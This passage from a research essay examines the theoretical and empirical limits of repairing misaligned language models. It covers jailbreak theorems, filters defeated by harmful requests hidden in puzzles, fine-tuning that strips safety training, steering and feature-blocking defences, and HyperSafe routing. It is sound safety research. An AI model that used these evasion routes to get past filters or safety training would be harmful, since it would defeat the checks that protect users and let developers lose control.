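So a random push cannot add knowledge of the answer, and neither can any other procedure that uses no outside data. A repairer who also has a clean run, training examples or a stronger model is limited only by what Y and that source contain together. The inequality also applies to everything the network contains, which may be much more than its answers show. If a copy of the knowledge survives in the weights, a repair can bring it back without supplying the knowledge itself, as relearning does after most unlearning. The information argument therefore sets a firm limit for facts that a model never learned or no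 longer stores, but a weak one for suppressed behaviour.

Sometimes the only surviving information about the right answer is a pattern in the other answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some limit as a clock does, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and asks it to add the results. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, even if the program always fails on x + y. The majority answer from 101 attempts with different values of u is right about 99% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs are faulty.

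Goldwasser and colleagues use the same idea to remove backdoors without detecting them. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Their proofs cover tasks whose right answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Most questions people ask a language model have no such known rule.

### One failure against every input

The quantifier argument is that a single failure is enough to break a guarantee, whereas a repair that restores it has to hold on every input. If a safeguard holds on 99.9% of harmful requests, the chance that it holds on 1,000 independent requests in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000. Attackers can also build on whatever came closest to working, so their requests aren't independent.

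Any guarantee carries this burden, whether the model has been repaired or was never damaged. In unlearning, the person removing the knowledge has to block every way of recovering a fact, while someone trying to recover it needs only one that works.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a version of this argument into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture:

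model = α × badly behaved part + (1 − α) × well-behaved part

They prove that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The number of sentences that is enough to guarantee this is:

length = (log(1/α) + constant) / β

Here β measures how different the two parts are, per sentence, and the constant depends on how close to the bad part the model has to get. Making the bad part 1,000 times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences, or about 0.3 to 1.4 sentences for the paper's estimates of β, which range from 5 to 20. Under this theorem, safety training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it therefore gives little protection.

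The theorem assumes that a model divides into such parts, that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. It also assumes that nobody intervenes in the model's activations while it runs. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, but that alone doesn't show that a consistently bad part exists. Wolf and colleagues could not isolate the parts of a real model, so their experiments used a stand-in, a version of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly.

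By the same reasoning, a prompt could bring out good behaviour in a mostly bad model if the model's good part met the same conditions. The defender is at a disadvantage because an opponent is allowed to write the prompt.

Adding filters around a model may not make up for the difficulty of repairing it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no prompt filter can catch every harmful prompt if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on hiding the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived, and the result covers only filters that can't see inside the model.

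Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters on current models and found that the rate of harmful output fell with more filtering but levelled off above zero. But they identified harm mainly by keywords, and a measure that wrongly flags some harmless replies would level off above zero even with a perfect filter.

### What steering can guarantee, and at what cost

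The 2023 theorem does not cover steering. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive a guarantee in the other direction. Written in terms of odds, it is:

new odds of an aligned reply ≥ old odds × e^(2Δλr)

Here r is the steering strength, Δ is the margin by which steering separates aligned replies from misaligned ones at the last layer, and λ converts steering strength into the size of the change at that layer. With r = 2.5 and Δλ = 0.5, which is at the low end of the values that fit their alignment measurements, the odds of an aligned reply rise about twelvefold. That takes a model from 25% aligned replies to 80%. If a jailbreak has already cut aligned replies to 0.1%, the same steering raises them only to 1.2%, and reaching 80% requires a strength of 8.3.

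A stronger push also reduces helpfulness more. Wolf and colleagues assume that the push affects the scores of right and wrong answers to unrelated questions at random, so small effects mostly cancel out and the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the strength. Under that rule, the loss at a strength of 8.3 is about 11 times the loss at 2.5, though the rule is accurate only for small strengths. In tests on Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to make the model's average behaviour aligned, with a moderate loss of accuracy on knowledge questions.

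If the push is strong enough, the guarantee covers any attack under which the push still separates good replies from bad ones, but a push that strong may also make the model useless. Later methods avoid some of this loss of usefulness by not pushing on every prompt. The matrix that Sheng and colleagues fitted adds almost nothing to harmless activations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when the model's internal state already points towards refusal, and the steered model scores close to the unsteered one on harmless tasks.

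A formal limit on alignment can be the same for repairing a model as for damaging it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the most that training can improve a model's score on some measure of good behaviour for a given KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a model that either refuses or answers, the minimum divergence needed to raise refusals from 10% to 90% is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, and the same minimum applies to lowering them from 90% to 10%.

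### Who edits last

Whoever changes a model's weights last determines how it behaves. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train them further, and the developer's later repairs won't change copies that people have already downloaded.

If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can act after an attacker does, which favours repair. Customers may be able to fine-tune the model through a paid service, but the developer can test the result and then repair or withdraw it. Users can still attack the model with prompts, though prompts do not change its weights.

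The available defences also depend on whether the model has already been fine-tuned. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyperSafe* that methods which protect a model during fine-tuning require control of that fine-tuning, so they can't help with a version someone else has already trained and released.

### Blocking the features behind misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking the internal features that control it. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on bad financial advice. From the layer 20 features that had changed, they kept 20 that could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model behave better. Because they selected features that worked in both directions, these features are not evidence that damage and repair are equally easy in general.

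They then trained the original model on the bad advice again, with an added penalty:

penalty = sum over the 20 features of (movement in the misaligned direction)²

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty counted movement away from the original model's activations in one direction only. They wanted a model that gave bad financial advice, as trained, but behaved normally on other subjects. Without the penalty, 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When they also froze all the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. Penalizing the same features worked for six kinds of bad training data and, at one setting, reduced misalignment by an average of 93%.

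Those results came after one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Copying the original model's layer-20 state into the misaligned model at each new token removed the misalignment, so the cause lay at or before that layer. A new search there found other features that could steer misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment consistently lower.

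This fits the quantifier argument, since the penalty has to cover every route to misalignment, while training can cause it through any route left open. However, the test was unusually hard because every pass continued to reward bad advice.

### Routing around the damage

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and adds a small side network, 3% to 4% of the model's size, which reads the model's activations and scores how harmful the prompt seems. If the score is high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. A separate network generates the side network's weights from the model's activations on 50 prompts, so nobody has to train a new safeguard for each fine-tuned version.

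Triggering a refusal takes much less information than correcting an answer, because the side network makes only one yes-or-no decision and the same refusal works for every harmful request. The side network also avoids the restriction in the proof by Ball and colleagues, since it has access to the model's internals. But it checks only the prompt, so it might miss a harmful request hidden in a puzzle that the model solves while writing its reply.

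Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 12 datasets kept out of HyperSafe's training. Fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful replies to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. HyperSafe reduced the share to below 1% for every dataset. The table gives average accuracy on the 12 tasks and the share of harmful replies on one of the three safety tests. It also includes the single-refusal repair by Zhang, He and colleagues.

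| Option | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: harmful replies | Qwen2-7B: accuracy | Qwen2-7B: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fine-tuned model | 69.3% | 22.4% | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| Return to the original model | 47.7% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 3.6% |
| Train on one refusal | 54.0% | 0.7% | 66.6% | 4.9% |
| Add HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% | 72.8% | 0.1% |

One-example recovery looks more damaging on these tasks than it did when judged mainly by refusals. In Llama, it lowered scores by at most 2.4 percentage points on six of the tasks, but accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. The model may have started refusing harmless questions or answering in a different format.

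HyperSafe's results may somewhat overstate how well it works. The harmless prompts in its training and testing came from the tasks the models had been fine-tuned for, while the harmful ones came from separate collections, so the side network could do well partly by recognising the task. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better test. *ALTSTEER* reports that another selective method, SafeSwitch, refused harmful requests well but became less useful on such a test. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the side network.

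### Acting on a diagnosis without a direct fix

Interpretability may still be useful when locating a fault does not make it possible to correct it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge a finding by whether it leads to better decisions, and that directly editing a model is only one such decision. They cite work by Agia and colleagues, who traced which demonstrations helped or harmed a robot's learning and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

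Orgad and colleagues accept that precise fixes inside a model are "not yet fully practical". They note that many studies use small models and artificial tasks, that most methods need access to the weights, and that prompting and fine-tuning often control models better. They therefore want researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives like these.

*BLOCK-EM* meets that standard. It balanced safety and performance on the trained task better than four alternatives, including steering and a general penalty for departing from the original model. Choosing features at random, or only by how much they had changed, worked less well or not at all, so the diagnosis contributed to the result. A diagnosis can also help someone decide when to refuse a prompt, as in HyperSafe, or when to reject a repair, as in the SAKIKO audits.

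### Repair, prevention or replacement

Loading an older copy of the weights is the only option here that reverses every change exactly. It fully answers the information argument, because the copy contains everything the repairer needs to know. But it discards whatever the model has learned since. In the HyperSafe experiments, returning to the original models lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Part of that drop is probably due to format, since the original Llama scored 39% on a set of yes-or-no questions, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

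Replacement also requires a good copy. An older copy can't correct an error that the model has always made, and it may contain an undetected backdoor.

| Option | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Information about the right behaviour | It may harm other abilities, and later training may undo it |
| Prevention | Control of training before the damage | Training may find a route that nobody blocked |
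| Routing | Control of how the model runs | It may block harmless requests, and anyone with the weights can remove it |
| Replacement | A trusted older copy | It loses everything learned since |

A developer who controls the model can combine these options, for example by routing harmful prompts to a refusal while retraining from an older copy with better safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can't impose routing or replacement on other people's copies. The developer must then rely on work done before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that later training has less to bring back.
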